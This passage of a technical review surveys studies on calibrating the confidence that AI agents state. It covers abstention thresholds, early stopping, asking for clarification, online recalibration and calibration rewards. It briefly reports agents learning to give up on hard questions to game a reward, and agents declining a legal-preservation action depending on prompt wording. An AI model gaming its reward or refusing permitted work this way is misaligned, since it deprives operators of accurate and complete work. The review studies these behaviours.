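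The correction succeeds in preventing a loss, and it shows that the operator shouldn't use these models for these questions. But the operator could get the same score by switching the model off. The correction did not find the few questions that the models could answer. If Gemma 3 4B had answered only the ones it could, it would have scored up to about 0.10. Adjusting the confidence can't raise the score to that level, but better information about each question might.

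Only Qwen3 30B scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, and its gain depended on the right threshold. Its score fell from 0.03 to zero when the researchers chose whichever of "answer" and "abstain" had the higher adjusted probability, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

Temperature scaling did worse than no correction, lowering Qwen3 30B's score from −0.07 to −0.10 and Gemma 3 4B's from −0.20 to −0.25. When it flattens the probabilities in a two-way choice, it raises low confidences towards 0.5, which can put a doubtful answer above a threshold of 0.25.

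### Telling the model what a mistake costs

An operator can also state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of having a program apply the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which offers 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, with instructions to maximize expected reward. A model following those instructions should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

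Most tests find that models respond weakly to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and expert questions from HLE. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

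The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with a threshold of k / (1 + k) on their stated confidence. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores, which the researchers had rescaled for the size of the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score stayed negative, so all ten models would have done better by never answering. The threshold was correct for accurate probabilities, but the models' stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85.

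A model that ignores the penalty may have inaccurate confidence estimates, or it may have accurate ones but not apply the threshold to them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated these explanations using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so t is the confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

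Moon also showed the models their own answers, gave them the probability that each answer was right, and asked whether to submit it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge can't explain that result, because the prompt supplied the probability.

The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. A developer who saw only the jump to 91% might conclude that the model was abstaining in response to the risk of error.

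Agents that use tools can be just as sensitive to wording. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test in which agents faced a legal order to preserve documents. The prompt either warned explicitly of the risk or stated the same order as a plain fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined to take the critical action in 100% of cases with the warning and 0% without it. GPT-5.4 declined in 95% and 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%. The test had just seven cases, only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and the effect did not consistently reappear in a second setting.

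Larger models respond somewhat to stated thresholds. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value as separate steps. This suggests that some models can do the calculation but don't do it unprompted.

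Training models to follow a confidence threshold has helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to thresholds in the prompt. After training on two thresholds, the model did not follow new ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt included one extra line. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed the test Moon had set beforehand, mainly because its decisions often differed from those of the rule it was trained on.

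When a program applies the threshold, raising it never makes the agent answer more questions. Moon used a program with recalibrated estimates of whether each answer was right, fitted on labelled examples from the same question sets. The program clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. A program is more dependable than the prompt when the operator has such examples.

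### Stopping a run halfway

An operator would save the most by stopping a failing run early. *Last Step Matters* tested whether operators could use stated confidence to do this on long web-search tasks. Five open models, with 27 billion to about a trillion parameters, answered 646 questions from three benchmarks, eight times each. They could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages, and they gave a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

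Confidence at the end of a run distinguished successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. The models were overconfident at both points. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, the success rate was 31% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34.

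The halfway ECE is hard to interpret because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, which a step can do even in a run that fails. The researchers also asked one model how likely the run was to reach the right answer, and its confidence still predicted success poorly until near the end, so the prompt's wording alone doesn't seem to explain why confidence ranked runs poorly early on.

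The researchers counted a run as a predicted failure when its confidence was below a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. The next table shows their average results as approximate counts per 100 runs, of which 62 fail.

| | Runs flagged | Failures caught | Successes flagged by mistake | Success rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 0.8 | 57 | 38 | 18 | 46% |
| Halfway, below 0.9 | 93 | 60 | 33 | – |
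| At completion, below 0.8 | 30 | 29 | 2 | 52% |
| At completion, below 0.9 | 54 | 47 | 6 | 68% |

(The last column is blank where only about seven runs remain.)

Halfway through a run, a confidence threshold of 0.9 catches nearly every failure, but only because it flags nearly every run. At completion, most flagged runs have failed, but those that pass the threshold succeed much less often than the agent's stated confidence implies. If an operator accepted every answer with a confidence of 0.8 or more, about half of those answers would be right.

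A different threshold would not fix the halfway results. The researchers tried every possible threshold for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, the share of flagged runs that failed stayed close to the overall failure rate across much of the range of thresholds. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't help either, because any threshold on the new scores flags the same runs as some threshold on the old ones.

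Early confidence may be uninformative because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. The correlation between confidence and final success was below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within the next five steps. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

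Agents working at a command line switched direction less often, and their confidence was more useful early on. Halfway through a run, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. A search agent can drop a bad idea without consequences, but commands change files, and the agent has to continue from the changed state. Early warnings also matter more in that setting because more of the damage is permanent.

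For web search, *Last Step Matters* recommends waiting until the end of the task to act on an agent's confidence. One method paused the agent to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 0.8. Another let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 0.9 and told the agent that its earlier answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks. A comparison with restarts chosen at random would show how much of the gain came from using confidence and how much came from trying again.

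Watching what an agent does may give an earlier warning than asking how confident it is. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

The number of steps an agent takes can also help predict whether it succeeds. Lin and colleagues tested four models in three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps, and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. In a related check, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* replaced GPT-5.1's combined confidence scores on household tasks with 1 divided by the length of the run. AUROC rose from 0.90–0.96 to 0.96–0.99 because failed runs were longer.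 On simulated websites, run length was a weak predictor of success.

Lin and colleagues also found that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late. Suppose an agent states 0.5 throughout, but runs that reach step 10 succeed 70% of the time and runs that reach step 40 succeed 30% of the time. With equal numbers of reports from each stage, the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But it would wrongly stop at step 10 with a threshold of 0.6, and wrongly continue at step 40 with a threshold of 0.4. Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately at each checkpoint, using only the runs that reached it.

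### Asking the user instead

An agent can also respond to doubt by asking a question. Its confidence may be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a question helps only with a vague request, so a single confidence value isn't enough to decide when to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore had agents separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. When uncertainty about the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

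The June study tested five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. It scored their decisions to ask questions using F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of vague requests that led to a question. On household tasks, mean F1 was 0.68 for agents that reported two numbers, 0.39 for agents that reported one confidence value, and 0.50 for agents that reported one value and kept their earlier values in memory. On shopping tasks, the scores were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

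These are large gains over weak baselines. An agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no vague request. The new method's F1 was roughly the same on household tasks and lower on shopping tasks. It decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% of the time on shopping tasks, compared with 50% for always asking.

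The study also varied the threshold. The table shows the share of vague requests that led to a question.

| | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, household | 62% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, household | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, shopping | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 64% | 83% | 49% |

GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions when the threshold was 0.75. The prompt described only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, so a model that used 0.5 for "at least one detail is missing" would ask at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. The same kind of bunching made the example agent drop from 60 tasks to none.

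Bunching doesn't explain the other rows. If the uncertainty scores had stayed the same, raising the threshold could only have reduced the number of questions, yet DeepSeek and GLM sometimes asked more. The scores must have changed between settings, which was possible because the threshold was part of the prompt and each setting needed new runs. An operator can make the behaviour more predictable by leaving the threshold out of the prompt and applying it to the reported score afterwards.

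Asking for more numbers may also distract an agent from its task. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% when agents gave one confidence value, 27.8% when they kept earlier values in memory, and 27.0% when they also rated the request. With about 2,500 runs per method, a drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much further on simulated websites, from 32% to 19%, but it hardly changed on household tasks.

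## Do corrections hold on other tasks and models?

The example agent succeeded on 60% of the tasks where it stated 0.9, so recalibration changed 0.9 to 0.6. If the agent then moves to easier work and succeeds on 95% of the tasks where it states 0.9, the old correction still outputs 0.6, which is 35 points too low. The raw confidence would have been only 5 points too low.

If a wrong action loses three times what a right one gains, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.75. With raw confidence, it acts on 60 of the easier tasks, gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and gains 57 − 9 = 48 units. With corrected confidence, it acts on none of them and forgoes those 48 units, although the same correction saved 36 units on the original tasks.

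A correction transfers when each stated confidence has the same success rate on the new tasks as on the old ones. The share of tasks at each confidence can change without making the correction less accurate. If the agent stated 0.9 on 90 new tasks and 0.7 on 10, and still succeeded on 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, its overall success rate would rise from 48% to 57% and the correction would remain exact. But because of the hard-easy effect, a model's confidence usually changes less than the difficulty of its tasks, so the success rate at a stated 0.9 is likely to change too.

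### One rule on seven datasets

Chen and colleagues write that ReConcile's table of voting weights "works out-of-the-box for all seven tasks". The tasks were two sets of commonsense questions, three of mathematics, one of date puzzles, and one about whether one text follows from another. Their evidence is the accuracy of the answers given by the team of models, mostly on 100 questions per task.

The result of a weighted vote depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Halving every weight would leave every result unchanged but would halve any weight that someone might read as a probability. A rule can therefore produce good votes on seven tasks and be badly calibrated on all of them.

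Judging by the models' own results, the rule is unlikely to calibrate confidence on every task. Working alone, Bard correctly answered 69.3% of the questions in StrategyQA but 33.7% of the algebra problems in AQuA. If it stated 0.9 on most questions in both sets, the rule would lower that to 0.8, about 11 points above its accuracy on StrategyQA and 46 points above its accuracy on AQuA. The vote could still work if the other agents' weights were inflated to a similar degree.

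Chen and colleagues also tested two other teams, one with GPT-4 and one with LLaMA-2-70B, and each beat its best single member on StrategyQA. The system as a whole therefore still works when some models are changed, though these tests don't isolate the contribution of the weights.

### A correction that keeps changing

Instead of fixing a rule in advance, a program can revise it as results come in. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, a paper revised in October, describes a method for a program that collects answers from several models and chooses one. MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model and band, it keeps a running average of accuracy and another of stated confidence, and uses their ratio as the correction:

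adjusted confidence = stated confidence × (running accuracy / running mean confidence)

If a model has been right 60% of the time at an average confidence of 0.90, the ratio of accuracy to confidence is 0.67, so a new confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60. The method caps results at 1.

Each new result moves both averages 4% of the way towards the latest values. Both averages start at the middle of the band, so their ratio is 1 and the first confidence stays unchanged. In the top band, they start at 0.833. If the model's first answer in that band has a confidence of 0.90 and is wrong, the running accuracy falls to 0.800 and the running confidence rises to 0.836. The next stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.86.

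MARGIN would gradually repair the failed correction in the opening example. If the agent states 0.90 every time, the adjusted value would rise on average from 0.60 to 0.82 after 25 easier tasks, 0.90 after 50 and 0.94 after 100. The disadvantage is that the noise would never average out. Even if the success rate stayed at 60%, the running accuracy would typically be off by about 7 points, because the method always gives weight to the latest few results.

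The ratio for a band with few results is unreliable, so MARGIN blends it with the model's overall ratio across all bands. With n results in a band, the band's ratio gets a weight of n / (n + 100), which is 20% after 25 results. If the band's ratio is then 0.5 and the overall ratio is 0.8, the blended ratio is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. MARGIN never uses results from other models.

Three bands are coarse for agents that rarely state low confidence. The example agent's two values, 0.9 and 0.7, both fall in the top band and get the same ratio. On its original 100 tasks, that ratio would be about 0.48 / 0.82 = 0.585. This would turn 0.9 into 0.53 and 0.7 into 0.41, but the correct values are 0.6 and 0.3. ECE would fall from 0.34 to 0.09.

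Overconfidence is the usual problem, but Armstrong proves that countering it by reacting faster to failures than to successes biases the estimate. If the true accuracy is 0.6 and the averages move twice as fast after a failure, the running accuracy settles around 0.43.

### Moving MARGIN to new tasks

Armstrong tested adaptation with nine cloud-served models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. Each correction method learned from one set of tasks, then carried what it had learned to another set, where it continued to receive results. In two tests, the tasks changed from short Python exercises (HumanEval or MBPP) to the hard part of BigCodeBench. In a third, they changed from science and engineering questions in MMLU to business questions in MMLU-Pro, and in a fourth, from school mathematics (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH).

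Five other online methods received the same results. Online Platt scaling adjusts its slope and intercept slightly after each result. Two histogram methods track the success rate in each of ten confidence bins. One uses only a model's last 200 results, and the other gives older results less weight. The remaining two methods track a model's overall accuracy over its last 200 results. One reports that accuracy as the confidence, and the other uses it to scale the stated confidence. The table gives ECE on the new tasks.

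| | HumanEval → BigCodeBench | MBPP → BigCodeBench | MMLU → MMLU-Pro | GSM8K → MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.187 | 0.262 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Histogram, fading | 0.281 | 0.251 | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| Histogram, last 200 | 0.411 | 0.379 | 0.072 | 0.087 |
| Accuracy of last 200, scaling | 0.414 | 0.385 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
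| Accuracy of last 200, replacing | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.083 |

MARGIN clearly beat all five methods on both transfers to BigCodeBench, and four of them on the transfer to MMLU-Pro. The comparison with the fifth, online Platt scaling, was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 0.012 in MARGIN's favour to 0.004 against it. On mathematics, only MARGIN's lead over online Platt scaling was statistically distinguishable from zero, and barely so.

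The large gaps on BigCodeBench probably come more from memory length than from ratios and bands. MARGIN's averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so results in a band. Three of the other methods use the last 200, but each model had only about 130 usable BigCodeBench results, so even at the end of the test their windows still contained easy exercises. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates from 4% to 0.5%, which gives it a memory of about 200 results, MARGIN's ECE after HumanEval rose to 0.471, worse than any other method in the table. Armstrong did not tune the methods for the new tasks, and a histogram with a shorter memory might do much better.

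Faster updates helped when the tasks switched from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, where a rate of 8% lowered ECE to 0.104. They did harm when little had changed. A rate of 8% was worse than 4% in two further tests, in which Armstrong checked the models' old programs against stricter test suites. An operator has to choose the rate before knowing how suddenly the tasks will change.

The number of bands mattered much less as long as it was small. Using one, two or five bands instead of three changed ECE by less than 0.003 on the four moves in the table. Using ten or twenty raised it by 0.03 to 0.07 on BigCodeBench, probably because each band then received fewer results, so those from the easy exercises took longer to outweigh.

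MARGIN did worse when it had no history. When it started directly on BigCodeBench with 18 models, it had a higher ECE than four of the five other methods. This is likely because it begins with no correction and adjusts by only 4% per result, whereas an average over a window uses the first result in full.

### Choosing between models

On BigCodeBench, the models with the highest average confidence tended to be the least accurate (r = −0.69 across the 18 models). When exactly one of two models' answers was right, it came from the more confident model only 42% of the time. After MARGIN's correction, that rose to 63%. This improvement depends on each model having its own correction.

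Armstrong also used the adjusted confidences as voting weights, again with no earlier history. Compared with weighting votes by raw confidence, this raised accuracy by 4.3 points on MBPP, from 87.9% to 92.3%, and by 14.0 points on BigCodeBench, from 13.9% to 27.9%. The gain of 0.8 points on HumanEval was inconclusive.

Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties. Votes combine only when two programs are identical, and models often state the same round number, so raw confidence left the top answer tied on 60% to 79% of tasks. A fixed list of model names then decided the winner. With ties broken at random, MARGIN still beat raw confidence by 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench, all clearly above zero. Armstrong does not claim that the group beat its strongest member.

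MARGIN requires a correctness result for every model's answer, including the answers it didn't select. Automated tests can supply these results for code, but many businesses would check only the answer they used. Armstrong simulated this by giving MARGIN, after the move to new tasks, results for only the model with the highest adjusted confidence. ECE rose from 0.130 to 0.465 on BigCodeBench after the move from HumanEval, and from 0.029 to 0.091 on MMLU-Pro. Models that MARGIN seldom selected kept their corrections from the old tasks. The other online methods had even higher ECE on BigCodeBench under this restriction.

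### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can change the confidence a model states, so that nobody has to adjust it afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared confidence error from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the average reward is

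p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets the highest average score by honestly stating p. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 scores 0.27. An honest model scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other rewards for honest probabilities would undermine accuracy. If the reward added the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works for any such score with suitable bounds, which the logarithm lacks.

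Logarithmic scoring is still usable if the confidence scale excludes complete certainty. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to train debating agents, converting whole-number scores from 0 to 10 into values strictly between 0 and 1. They also reward correct answers after discussion, so that agents learn to use one another's confidence. Their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks, although one of the methods also changed how the debate chose its starting answers.

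Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
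| Reward with squared confidence error | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the combined reward transferred better than the alternatives, but the model's ECE was still seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was about the same as with a reward for correctness only.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer with the same kind of reward in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.065 on MATH-500, but 0.218 on coding problems, 0.404 on logic questions and 0.562 on the science questions in GPQA. All of the error was overconfidence. On GPQA, the model was right 38% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 94%.

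The difficulty of the questions may explain as much of this as the change of subject. ECE was 0.243 and 0.321 on two sets of hard competition mathematics, which is much closer to the training data. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's stated confidence before training, so we can't tell from their results whether the reward slightly improved calibration on the new subjects or made it worse.

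Their own method stops the model at several points in its reasoning, makes it answer several times, and measures how often it is right. The reward increases with the difference between the model's confidence at promising points and at unpromising ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051 on coding, 0.145 on logic and 0.102 on GPQA.

However, this method uses a probe, a small extra network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, instead of asking the model for a number. A model trained only for correctness had ECEs of 0.130, 0.154 and 0.110 with the same kind of probe, so most of the advantage over stated confidence on logic and science seems to come from the probe.

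### Training agents that search

None of the training studies so far gave the model a tool. Xuan and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. They tested them on held-out questions from the same datasets and on SimpleQA-verified, a separate set of 1,000 factual questions.

They found that the reward used by Damani and colleagues often made agents less accurate. Under it, a wrong answer earns 0 if the agent states a confidence of 0. An attempt with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.04 if the agent states 0.2, and −0.05 if it states 0.5. An overconfident agent can therefore increase its reward by giving up on hard questions and stating a confidence of 0.

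Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that is always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. A right answer earns at least 1, plus a bonus that rises with confidence, while a wrong answer earns at most 0, minus a penalty proportional to the squared confidence. If the bonus and penalty have equal weight, the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If the penalty weighs twice as much, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most at a stated confidence of about 43%.

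| | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE, Natural Questions | Accuracy, SimpleQA-verified | ECE, SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, new reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
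| Qwen2.5-7B, new reward | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-4B, squared error | 28.5% | 0.115 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B, new reward | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

The very low ECEs with the squared-error reward are misleading, because all three models answered fewer SimpleQA-verified questions correctly. The new reward kept accuracy roughly the same and cut ECE on the unfamiliar questions by about two thirds. It also raised AUROC on those questions for all three models, which rescaling alone would not do.

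ECE under the new reward was lower on SimpleQA-verified than on the familiar questions, but right and wrong answers also seem easier to tell apart on SimpleQA-verified. Even the agents trained only for correctness had a higher AUROC there, between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 on Natural Questions. The change in task was also modest, since both sets contain short factual questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that confidence improves with distance from the training data.

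Xuan and colleagues then replaced the stored Wikipedia with live web search. Accuracy on SimpleQA-verified rose to between 70% and 85%, and they report that agents trained with the new reward remained better calibrated than those trained only for correctness. This is a good test of whether the correction transfers to another version of a tool. Their comparison with simpler corrections was weaker, because they used temperature scaling with a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of fitting it to past results.

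They also used the new reward to train a separate mathematics agent that runs code. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. Because this agent was trained separately, the experiment shows that the reward is useful in another domain, but not that confidence trained in one domain transfers to another.

### Predicting failure during a run

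In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a long task, the probability that the whole run would succeed. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent attempted each task six times, and each attempt's final result became the label for all its steps. The reward for each step was 1 − (confidence − result)², which again favours stating the honest probability.

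Hathidara tried four versions of the reward on live runs. On new household tasks, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. Always stating a confidence of 0.057 would have given a Brier score of 0.054. As Hathidara points out, most of the improvement in these two measures therefore came from learning that success was rare.

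Two versions of the reward included a bonus for staying near 0.5, which kept confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. But the bonus also made the reward highest when stated confidence was closer to 0.5 than the true probability. For a step with a 6% chance of success, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of about 18%. This probably explains why these two versions had an ECE of about 0.115, while the two that rewarded distance from the group's average confidence had an ECE of about 0.053.

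The first three steps give better evidence that the agent's confidence carries useful information. After training, AUROC on those steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and the most confident tenth of steps belonged to successful runs 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. Training the agent only to use the right format had little effect. The task success rate stayed at about 20%.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. AUROC within tasks was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. The agent had become better at recognising tasks it tends to fail, but not at telling when a particular attempt was going wrong. An operator could use the agent's confidence to assign tasks, but has less reason to use it to stop and restart runs.

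The method did somewhat better in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. That agent was retrained on TextWorld with new results. Live tests on WebShop, a simulated shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained 10 open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before the model answered, a probe at the end of its network predicted its accuracy.

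Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option. They defined consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

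Training produced large gains on topics held out from the training data. The models' stated confidence before training had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. But on the science and medical questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it reliably chose a wrong answer to many questions.

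On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic questions were similar to the training questions, and their difficulty fell between that of groups the model had already seen, whereas the held-out medical questions covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency instead.

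Yax and colleagues also used text similarity to measure how far each test question was from the training data. Predictions followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely when the question was farther away (r = 0.49). The researchers suggest that models learn how often they are right on familiar kinds of question, and rely on the consistency of their answers elsewhere.

A model can give the same wrong answer as consistently as a right one, so consistency cannot reveal a repeated mistake. Suppose a model is highly consistent on 100 questions in a new field and gets 80 right. If it predicts 0.8 for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the right ones. In another field where it gets only 50 of 100 right with the same consistency, the same prediction would be 30 points too high. Sampling more answers would not help,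 because the model would keep repeating its mistakes. A failed software test or a reliable source could reveal them.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and all three extra answers repeated the error in four of those cases. The other made eight, and all three repeated it in two. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between answers did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that is not available from a few repeated answers, although a test with so few errors is weak evidence.

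The limits that Yax and colleagues found may not fully apply to agents. Their models answered without reasoning or tools, while an agent's search results and error messages can provide evidence that isn't in the model's memory. But Hathidara's household agent shows a similar pattern. It learned which tasks it tends to fail and could state this before receiving any feedback from its actions.

### What changed, and whether anyone checked new answers

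These studies use "generalization" and "transfer" for several kinds of change. In some studies, the correction also used results from the new setting, which makes the problem much easier.

| | What changed | New results available? | Outcome in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions, subjects, some models | No | Good votes, calibration not established |
| Armstrong | Difficulty, sometimes subject | Yes, after each task | ECE 0.03 to 0.13 |
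| Damani and colleagues | Questions and subjects | No | ECE 0.21, up from 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues, squared-error reward | Subject | No | ECE 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Xuan and colleagues, SimpleQA-verified | Questions | No | ECE 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Xuan and colleagues, live search | Version of the search tool | No | Better than training for correctness only |
| Xuan and colleagues, mathematics | Subject and tool | Yes, new training | ECE 0.06 on MATH-500, 0.57 on AIME 2024 |
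| Hathidara, TextWorld | Environment | Yes, new training | Better ranking in early steps |
| Yax and colleagues | Topic or subject | No | Predictions followed consistency |

Corrections made without new results held up best when the new questions resembled the old ones, as in the search tests by Xuan and colleagues. The general calibrator that was applied to GAIA without new labels had a similar ECE, about 0.12, but could barely identify failures. New results helped MARGIN adapt, but the mathematics agent was still very overconfident on AIME after retraining.

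None of these studies fitted a correction to one model and tested it on another. ReConcile's table is the closest case, but Chen and colleagues wrote it by hand and judged it by votes. MARGIN starts each new model with no correction. An operator who upgrades a model therefore has little evidence that the old correction still applies, even if the tasks stay the same.

Checking a few new answers can reveal a large change. Suppose the old correction maps a stated confidence to 0.6, but the true success rate at that confidence is now 0.95. At least nine of ten checked answers will then be right 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% of the time if the rate were still 0.6. Detecting a smaller change, from 0.6 to 0.7, with 80% probability takes about 180 checked answers at that stated confidence.
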